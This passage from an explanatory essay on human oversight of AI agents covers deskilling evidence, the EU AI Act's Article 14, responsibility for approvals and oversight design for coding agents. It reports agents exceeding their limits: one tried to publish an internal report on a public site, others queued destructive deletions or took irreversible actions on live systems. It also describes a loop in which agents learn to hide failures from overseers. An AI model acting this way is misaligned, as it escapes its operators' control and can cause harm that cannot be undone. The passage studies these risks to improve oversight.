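The comparison can't settle whether AI caused the fall, because anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have contributed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the two groups of patients differed. Zhou adds that it is unclear from the study by Budzyń and colleagues whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to unaided examinations, and that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking. The later patients included more men, who tend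 to have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger patients tend to have fewer. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

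In comments published in The Hospitalist, the researchers said the drop was larger in centers that had started with higher detection rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a center that did unusually well in one three-month period, partly by luck, will probably do less well in the next.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling. A Norwegian trial has since found no such effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

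| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they kept almost none of the gain, so the AI doesn't seem to have taught them much.

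Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If AI did cause the Polish doctors' decline, it may have changed a habit that people can recover. That seems likelier than skill decay, since doctors with decades of experience probably wouldn't forget how to find adenomas in a few months, but they might get used to waiting for AI to mark them. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when AI was assisting.

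The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the statistical uncertainty allows for a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The less experienced doctors were also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden some deskilling.

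### Patriot missile crews

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air defense units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. In automatic mode, the Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what went wrong. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, led the Army Research Laboratory's investigation of the human factors involved.

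After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army trusted the Patriot missile system so much that it assigned less experienced people to its crews and trained them less. Their training was largely what an Army board of inquiry called "rote drills", which prepared crews to follow procedures but not to question the machine. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

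The F-18 case also involved a loss of awareness. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone could check before the system fired. When the radar falsely showed a ballistic missile, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. The units under him were in automatic mode, so the system fired. Hawley says the officer either didn't know this or forgot it in the rush.

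The Patriot case is therefore weak evidence of skill decay, though people sometimes cite it as an example. The Army had never properly taught the crews to question the system's output, so they had not forgotten how. Ding (2024) puts more weight on the software, arguing that contractors and senior procurement officials made the decisive choices and that a better Army culture would not have prevented the malfunction. Hawley also criticizes how the Army developed the system, so the two accounts are compatible. But their difference in emphasis matters for prevention, because better crew training would not fix the fault that made the radar show false missiles.

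### Programmers learning with AI

The best experimental evidence on failure to learn comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two short tasks using Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

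The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's account of the trial. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned to debug.

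More than half the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and the group without AI scored higher on average at every experience level. Experienced programmers therefore also risk failing to learn when they use AI for unfamiliar work.

How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal.

| How they used it | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
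| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. The main result is stronger because Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned people to the two conditions. Anthropic also had little commercial reason to publish it. But the quiz came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group remembered a month later. The assistant was a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people wouldn't have to think about what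 to ask, but they didn't test this.

Other studies have similar findings and similar gaps. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used AI help more when it was cheaper, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces. Signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of elite competitions that forbid AI. The elite competitors may have used AI to add to their practice rather than replace it, or they may have been better learners to start with.

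*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why larger studies haven't settled how AI affects skill formation. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. Workplace data cover huge numbers of people, but they record what people produce with AI, not what they could do without it. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

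### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues applied Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concluded that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that extended use of AI weakens the attention, critical thinking and job knowledge that supervisors need, and that developers make this worse by designing agents for speed and easy approval.

They also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. A tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads well. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it to train the next version of the agent. Over time, even if nobody intends it, training favors plans that people approve quickly, such as short, confident ones that are easy to skim. Supervisors scrutinize these plans even less. An agent that learns which failures people usually catch could also learn to hide its other failures.

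Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and do not demonstrate it in a real product. The loop also depends on developers treating approvals as proof of good work. A developer could interrupt it by having independent reviewers check a sample of approved actions and training the agent on their findings instead of the approvals.

The evidence that supervisors themselves lose skills is weaker than often claimed, because much of it concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people who oversee agents. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which essay writers' brains showed less connectivity when they used a language model. That may only mean that they were working less hard at the time, which is usually why people use tools.

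One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize, often while following a long plan. This explains well why supervising an agent is harder than checking search results, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it over time. To find out, researchers would have to test supervisors without AI before they start and again after a year or two, and compare them with similar people who still do the work themselves.

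### Skills that people can let go

People have long relied on tools they couldn't reproduce. Few programmers could write the machine code their compiler produces, and hardly anyone thinks they should practice it. Shen and Tamkin themselves left code writing out of their quiz, partly because remembering exact syntax will matter less as AI improves.

People may also gain new skills as they lose old ones. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do. Doing familiar work faster accounted for 45%, work previously beyond their reach for 36.9%, and new kinds of work, such as building for and directing agents, for 12.4%. These figures are self-reported, and people don't always judge their own learning well. Choudhuri also argues that AI supplies skill faster than it supplies reliable judgment of its own work, so developers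 still need enough judgment to make up the difference.

The case for letting a skill go is strongest when the tool works reliably under known conditions, people can check the result without having the skill, and nobody will have to do the job by hand in an emergency. A compiler meets all three conditions, while an AI agent meets them for some parts of its work.

| Skill | Can the shop's engineers let it go? | Why |
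|---|---|---|
| Remembering exact syntax | Yes | Mistakes usually show up at once, and anyone can look up the answer |
| Writing routine code | Mostly | Agents do it well, though novices may need to write some in order to learn to read it |
| Tracing a fault through a large program | Not while people have to take over from agents | The faults that reach them are the ones the agents couldn't fix |
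| Restoring the last working version | No | It stops the damage while somebody looks for the cause |
| Knowing how much tax an order should carry | No | Without this, nobody can tell whether a repair worked |

The shop will probably be able to let more skills lapse as agents improve. If agents trace faults better than any engineer, and a second system that works differently can check their answers, few people may need to debug by hand. Knowing what the correct result looks like is harder to give up, because the people who set the agents' goals need that knowledge too.

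### Regular work by hand

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, including unaided practice, rotation and having people judge before they see the AI's answer. They don't report trials testing whether these preserve the skills of people who supervise agents, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of work.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Some operators apparently wanted to, since at one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to keep them from switching it to manual.

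How often people need to practice depends on the skill. The pilots in the 1971 study had lost much of their procedural skill after four months, so an annual refresher would probably be too infrequent for such skills. Casner and colleagues recommend practicing thinking skills more often, but their study couldn't test whether this helps with navigation, because none of the 16 pilots ever practiced navigating the old way.

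The Polish colonoscopy study incidentally tested whether mixing aided and unaided work preserves skill. After they started using AI, doctors in the study performed 734 examinations with it and 648 without, so nearly half their work was still unaided. If AI did cause the fall in detection, that unaided work did not prevent it. Perhaps doctors need feedback on what they missed, or a reminder to search the whole screen when the AI is off.

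For programmers, the practice should probably include getting stuck, because solving errors seems to be how Shen and Tamkin's unaided group learned. An engineer who picks the easiest repair of the month and finishes it in 20 minutes may learn little. She also has to work without the agent, which is hard to guarantee. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in another about 25% did so despite a warning. A company that wants its engineers to practice unaided should switch the agent off for the task and extend the deadline.

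### Rehearsing rare failures

Working by hand gives people little experience of very rare failures, so airlines and armies use simulators. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behavior of a process, but that people could learn fast, accurate reactions only on one that closely matched the real process.

Choosing what to rehearse is difficult. Seven of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study said they at least sometimes practiced dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, but they did no better than the others on any of the three failures. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, so pilots learn those instead of a general way to investigate. With so few pilots, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

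Hawley reports that after 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its training and taught crews to question the system's identifications. Crews still made the same sort of mistake in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He recommends training on "tough cases" that stretch people's understanding, with more time to learn from them. Bainbridge similarly argued that nobody can simulate unknown faults, but people can practice solving problems with the information they have. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to supply intelligence.

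Software companies have an advantage in preserving these skills because they can rehearse on a copy of the real system. Each month, a company could break the copy in a different way, give an engineer the agent's misleading report that all is well, and time how long she takes to find the fault. Changing the fault would test whether she can investigate, not just remember the previous answer.

### Judging first, and changing places

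A supervisor can keep exercising her judgment by recording her own view before she sees the agent's. Before opening the tax repair, for example, she could write down where she thinks the error is and which tests should change. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this mainly to stop the agent's answer from influencing hers, but it also leaves a record of how often she was right.

Judging first may also preserve skill. The logic-puzzle researchers linked weaker learning to AI help that replaced people's own reasoning, and the programmers who asked the AI only about concepts did fairly well on Shen and Tamkin's quiz. But neither study tested judging first over months of supervision. Mitchell and colleagues note that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. The method takes too long for routine prompts, so a company might reserve it for a few important plans each week.

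Not every kind of rotation helps supervisors keep their skills. Moving people between supervising and doing the work gives them practice, though the caveat from the colonoscopy study applies. Moving them between supervising jobs may relieve boredom, but each newcomer has to learn what is going on, like the plant operators who came in early. Moving them out of the job can prevent them from becoming good at it. Hawley blames routine Army personnel practices for taking Patriot operators out of hands-on roles before they are truly proficient.

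### Protecting novices

None of this will do much for people who never had the skill. A company could have new engineers do some of their work without agents until they pass an unaided test, and only then let them supervise. The Codeforces results fit this approach, because the researchers think competitions without AI screen out people who used it as a substitute for practice. But a test alone only selects people who have already learned the skill and doesn't teach it to the rest.

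A complete ban on novices using AI may not be necessary. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two people who had the AI write their code and then questioned it until they understood the code had the highest average score. Two people are too few to prove that this works, but the idea is easy to try. A mentor could let a novice use an agent and then ask her to explain the change, predict what would break it and fix a fault the mentor has added. Anthropic also points to the learning modes some AI products offer, though its trial did not test them.

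Novices who would benefit from the training may object, correctly, that it makes them slower than their colleagues. A company that judges them by how much code they produce rewards them for skipping it.

### What practice costs

Work done for practice costs more than the same work done by an agent. If a repair takes an engineer four hours by hand but half an hour when she supervises an agent, one practice repair a month adds 42 hours a year to her work. For ten engineers at $100 an hour, that comes to $42,000 a year.

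Suppose also that the engineers have to take over from the agents twice a year, and that each hour of disruption costs the shop $20,000. The practice pays for itself if it shortens each disruption by a little over an hour. If only three engineers practice, the cost falls to $12,600 and the practice breaks even if it saves about 19 minutes per disruption, but one of the three always has to be available.

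If the agents improve and people have to take over only once in five years, practice for all ten engineers would have to shorten that one disruption by 10.5 hours to break even. The engineers would also have less real experience, so they would need the practice more. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. A manager looking for savings might cut that training after four years with no visible benefit.

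When doctors keep in practice by working without AI, they may harm patients. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. If those figures apply, a doctor working unaided will find adenomas in about eight fewer patients out of every 100, so practicing on recordings would be fairer to patients. But the experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found no more polyps with AI than without it, so unaided practice by doctors like them may not harm patients.

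A company that won't pay for practice can still avoid depending on skills its staff have lost. It can limit agents to work it can stop and undo, or pay for an automatic backup that works differently from the agent. Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, to failures too fast for any operator to handle. She wrote that nobody should build the plant if such a response was impossible and the consequences of a failure were unacceptable.

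## Legal duties and responsibility for oversight

For some uses of AI, the law sets a minimum for what human supervisors must be able to do. The main EU rule is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It almost certainly doesn't cover the agent that repairs the online shop's tax code, but it would cover an agent that sifts the shop's job applications. A shop that built such an agent itself could have the duties of both a provider (the company that develops a system) and a deployer (the organization that uses it), according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

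Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a high-risk system remains high-risk even with a person in the loop. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The first three paragraphs of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page require the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

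Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database.

| Clause | Requirement | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and detect and deal with anomalies | The ability to perform anomaly detection |
| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | The ability to perform it well |
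| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | The ability to judge the output |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Authority |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Authority |
| 5 | Two people separately verify and confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it | Performing authorization |

Article 14(4) requires providers to enable people to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to approve every action, and only the biometric rule in Article 14 requires people to authorize each case. Article 14 mostly protects people's authority over the system and the abilities they need to exercise that authority. It doesn't specify who is responsible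 for the harm when oversight fails.

A shop could argue that it meets the duty to monitor without having someone read logs all day, as long as a model flags suspicious decisions and a trained person investigates them. Understanding what the system can and can't do is harder with a general-purpose agent, whose weaknesses may change with each new version.

The clause on automation bias requires only awareness, which is a weak remedy. The students whom Skitka taught about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. It also discusses how hard the requirement will be to enforce. A provider could present a page of training material as evidence, and nobody could easily prove that a particular supervisor was unaware.

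Overriding and stopping an agent can also be complicated. The authority to override an email is useful only before the agent sends it. Suppose the manager stops the refund agent after it has paid 1,400 of 3,000 customers. The halt is safe only if somebody can tell which customers already have their money. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend stop controls that work outside the agent's reasoning, so that it can't tamper with them. They also recommend gentler options, such as slowing or pausing the agent, and make whoever controls the software environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects.

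The two-person rule for biometrics is the strictest clause, but it doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is wide, since those are some of the most likely uses of biometric systems. Requiring two separate checks is sensible, because Skitka's pairs, who shared one monitoring job, did no better than people working alone.

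### When Article 14 applies

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 now applies from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The wording of the article didn't change.

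A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Developers replace the models underlying agents every few months, so if a new model counts as a significant design change, few agents would stay exempt for long.

The same regulation softened the Act's separate duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now help their staff develop AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For high-risk systems, the stricter requirement for competent overseers will still apply once the postponed rules take effect.

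The Commission still has to publish guidelines on how to apply Article 14. The European standard on human oversight is also unfinished. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with comments open until October 7. It sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring, none of which is approval of every action. The draft also has sections on overloaded supervisors, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. Companies that follow a standard the EU has formally adopted for the Act are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so these details may matter more in practice than the article's general wording.

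### The Singapore principle

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) has no legal force, but unlike Article 14 it deals specifically with agents. It acknowledges that as agents' work grows longer and more complex, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". It calls instead for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use other AI systems to help oversee it.

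They cite a Singapore government framework with four triggers as a guide to where the points should be. The examples show how the shop might apply these triggers.

| Trigger | At the shop |
|---|---|
| A high-stakes decision | Changing how the checkout calculates tax |
| An irreversible action | Emailing 3,000 customers |
| Outlier behavior | Ten times the usual number of refunds in an hour |
| A boundary the user has set | Any payment over $500 |

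Under the same principle, developers build the means for an agent to pause and ask, and deployers choose which kinds of oversight to use. When agents delegate to other agents, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep oversight coherent across the whole chain.

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the consensus, including employees of companies that sell agents. Those companies benefit from fewer approval prompts, so their employees' agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. The experiments on approval fatigue are a better reason to accept the premise.

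Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's level of autonomy, which suggests that a more autonomous agent needs more oversight. The Singapore principle allows looser approval requirements for an agent that performs reliably. A company can satisfy both by replacing approvals with better monitoring as the agent improves, but it would probably breach Article 14 if it dropped approvals in a high-risk use without replacing them.

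Earned autonomy also depends on how the company measures performance. If a manager corrected the agent's mistakes during the trial period, the finished refunds will make the agent look better than it is. The company should instead assess the refunds the agent proposed before she corrected them, and start a new record when the model changes.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on how officials should oversee algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some protect an official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and some demand that human involvement be meaningful. Green argued that all of them rely on people to oversee algorithms in ways they mostly can't. Research shows that people often defer to algorithms when they shouldn't, and also override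 them in the wrong cases.

Green's more original point is that an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm it would otherwise have had trouble justifying, because a policy counts the official as a safeguard. If the algorithm then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch it. A rule that appears to protect the public may therefore leave nobody properly accountable for a bad system.

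The evidence on agents supports the claim about human ability, at least for routine approvals, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among the prompts they reviewed. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can. The claim about legitimacy is harder to establish, because researchers would have to find out whether agencies would have rejected these systems if they could not have pointed to an official overseeing them. If an agency would have used the algorithm anyway, having an official check it, even poorly, may be better than having no check.

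Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public would then review that case through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead.

The shop could run a small version of this test with its hiring agent. It could mix 40 strong applications with many weak ones, present them all to a manager as the agent's rejections, and count how many of the strong ones she rescues. If she rescues only six, the shop can't honestly cite her review as the reason the agent is safe to use. It could then give her fewer applications and more time and test again, or stop using the agent to reject people.

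This would improve on Article 14, which requires effective oversight but doesn't spell out such an experiment. The experiment would cost money, and its result might hold only until the model is replaced. The fair comparison is with how the shop would hire without the agent. A manager who reads 400 applications alone also rejects good candidates, so a failed oversight test shows that her review adds little protection, but it doesn't show that the agent is worse than she is.

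### Why authority may matter anyway

Defenders of human oversight reply that accuracy isn't its only purpose. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists accountability and the preservation of human judgment in decisions that affect people's lives as ethical reasons for oversight. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, distinguishes several roles a person can have in an automated decision, including correcting errors, justifying the decision, protecting the dignity of those it affects and being accountable for it.

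Contestability, people's ability to challenge a decision, is the strongest of these reasons. The EU's data protection law gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome. Bengio and colleagues note that Article 86 of the AI Act also lets people affected by certain AI decisions get an explanation of the decision's main elements. Suppose the hiring agent rejects an applicant because of a two-year gap in her work history, and she appeals, explaining that she was caring for her father. The person who reads her appeal has a specific question to answer and a fact the agent didn't have.

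Reviewing appeals is a much better use of a person's time than approving the agent's rejections one after another, because there are fewer appeals and each comes with a reason to look closely. Green's evidence about routine oversight doesn't show that people handle appeals badly. But appeals help only those who know about the decision and have the time and confidence to challenge it, so the shop would still need audits to find mistakes that nobody complains about.

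The argument from dignity is that important decisions about people's lives shouldn't be made without another person considering their case. Many people seem to feel this, and it could justify human involvement even if a machine made fewer mistakes. It doesn't justify a token review, though. If a manager confirms an applicant's rejection in five seconds, nobody has considered her case, and telling her otherwise would be misleading.

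Accountability requires somebody who can give reasons for the decision and change it. That could be the head of hiring, who chose the agent and its criteria, even if she never saw this application. These arguments support keeping real authority with people and making somebody answerable to those the decision affects, but they don't show that a person must give every authorization.

### The moral crumple zone

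In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even though that person had only limited control. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the reputations of the technology and the company behind it.

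One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel suggested that a valve had closed, but the valve had only received the signal to close and was stuck open. Much of the blame still went to the operators. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but the design of the automation had contributed to both the situation and their lack of practice in handling it.

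The crash of Uber's test vehicle in Tempe partly fits the pattern. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the operator was charged with negligent homicide and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber settled with the victim's family, so it didn't escape all consequences. The operator is also a less sympathetic example than the operators at Three Mile Island because a television show was playing on her phone, though she could deserve some of the blame and still receive too much of it.

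AI agents could create many more such cases. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who get messages telling them to check the output but have few ways to do it well. If an agent deletes a customer database after an engineer clicks "allow", the log will show her name beside the deletion, but not that she had answered 140 prompts that day or that nobody had told her what the command would do.

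### When it is fair to hold someone responsible

Faas and colleagues summarize four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize the risk, control over her own conduct (she isn't exhausted or drunk, for example) and the intention to do the job properly. These conditions are also a reasonable starting point for deciding when blame is fair, because a company shouldn't blame someone for failing at a job it made impossible. Time should be considered separately, since even a rested and well-informed overseer can have too little of it.

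The overseer is most clearly responsible for one of these conditions, her own intentions. The company largely determines her knowledge, time, power and workload. She deserves blame if she ignores a clear warning because she can't be bothered to read it, but not if the prompt left the warning out.

Consider an engineer who has to answer 200 approval prompts a day on top of her other work.

| Time per prompt | Total per day |
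|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |

A reviewer who spends five seconds on each prompt can do the rest of her job but can't investigate anything, while spending two minutes on each would leave her little time for other work. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, people had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

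She probably lacks the necessary knowledge as well, because most prompts show a command without its effects. Her power is also doubtful, because although she can click "refuse", she will learn not to if each refusal delays a release and her manager complains about delays. By the fiftieth prompt, she may be too tired to read carefully, even if she means well.

A reviewer who answers 200 approval prompts a day will answer 44,000 over 220 working days. If one in 1,000 is dangerous and she refuses 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's testers did, she will stop about six dangerous actions in a year and approve about 38. Whoever designed the job could have known roughly how many she would approve, though not which ones. It would be unfair to treat each one as her personal failure, and the person who set the workload should answer for them.

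She would still be at fault for approving a command she knew was dangerous, or for telling her manager that she reads every prompt when she doesn't. If she got five prompts a day, each with the command's likely effects and a way to ask questions, and could refuse without being punished, it would be fair to hold her responsible for a careless approval.

A company that uses an AI agent usually remains responsible to outsiders for what the agent does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The developer may also have to pay. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for certain kinds of harm from a defect without proving that the developer was negligent. The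 directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

### Oversight exercised in advance

If the person who approves each action can't fairly answer for it, someone who acts earlier may be better placed to do so. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people should exercise much of their oversight before the agent starts. In their proposal, whoever delegates the work writes a "normative agenda" that states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back. After the agent has worked for a while, the same person inspects the results and revises the agenda.

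Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. In one week it declines many meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot that was already taken. But most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. Supervising students is one of her main duties, and she would object if she saw the pattern. She wouldn't notice it by approving the refusals one at a time, because each one is reasonable.

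Baum and colleagues explain this by distinguishing proximal from distal reasons. A proximal reason is close to a single action, such as the clash in her calendar. A distal reason is a broader plan, value or duty, such as her commitment to her students. An agent tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the agent's behavior. This agent tracks her calendar perfectly but not her commitment to her students, and she can correct that only by making the commitment explicit.

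The approach still includes approvals, because the agenda specifies when the agent must stop and ask. Baum and colleagues consider it arguably in line with Article 14. That seems right, but only if people can also monitor, override and stop the agent while it runs, since the article requires effective oversight during use.

Baum and colleagues also hold that the person who sets the agenda is answerable for what the agent does, even if she wasn't at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Being answerable here means owing the people affected an explanation and a justification, which is different from deserving punishment. She meets the conditions for fair responsibility better than the engineer with 200 prompts because she can spend an afternoon on the agenda, knows her own commitments, and can change the rules or choose not to use the agent.

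Her foresight is still limited, like that of the participants in Yan's experiment, whose rules stopped fewer excessive actions than approving each action did. If she were blamed for every failure, the moral crumple zone would move from the person who approves actions to the person who writes the rules. Baum and colleagues' four types of failure help prevent this because responsibility may lie in a different place for each type. The last column shows one plausible way to assign responsibility in the email agent's case.

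| Failure | What went wrong | Who should mainly answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never wrote that students take priority | The head of the group |
| Translation | The software turned "students" into a list of last year's students | Whoever built or configured the software |
| Compliance | The agent had the right rule and ignored it | The agent's developer |
| Inspection | The pattern was in the weekly report, and she didn't read it | The head of the group, if she had time to read it |

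## A worked allocation for a company's coding agents

Suppose the online shop has grown, and four engineers now supervise the 40 coding agents that maintain its software. The shop has to decide which oversight functions the engineers perform, which they have authority over but don't perform, and who is accountable for the results. Some of the numbers in this case come from published tests, but most are invented.

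| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions | 500 per agent, 20,000 a day in all | Invented |
| Dangerous actions | One in 10,000, or two a day | Invented |
| Plans | One per agent, 40 a day | Invented |
| Finished pieces of work | 200 a day, about 100 actions each | Invented |
| Irreversible actions | 0.8%, or 160 a day | Anthropic's sample of tool calls |
| Automated reviewer | Misses 11% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones | Two Anthropic tests of different versions |
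| Careful decisions | 20 per engineer, 80 a day in all | Invented |

A dangerous action here is a clearly harmful one, such as wiping the live database. Subtler mistakes count as faulty work. A careful decision takes about ten minutes, so 20 decisions take three hours and 20 minutes of an engineer's day.

### What nobody can undo

| Function | Work per day | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | 40 plans, plus standing limits | Nothing, until an agent acts on the plan |
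| Anomaly detection | 20,000 actions to watch | A leak that nobody notices in time |
| Authorization | 20,000 actions to allow or block | Published data, emails to customers, deletions without a backup |
| Audit | 200 finished pieces of work | Permanent harm done before the audit |

At Anthropic, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another agent queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The automated reviewer stopped both. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists irreversible actions that agents from several other vendors, including Replit and Cursor, took on live systems.

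The company's agents take 160 irreversible actions a day, twice what its engineers can review carefully, so it has to reduce the number first. It could hold outgoing emails for an hour, move deleted files to a folder that it empties after 30 days, and take away passwords the agents don't need. If these changes deal with 100 of the actions and fixed rules allow or forbid another 35, that leaves 25 a day for a person to review.

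### Comparing the checkers

The detection rates come from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands.

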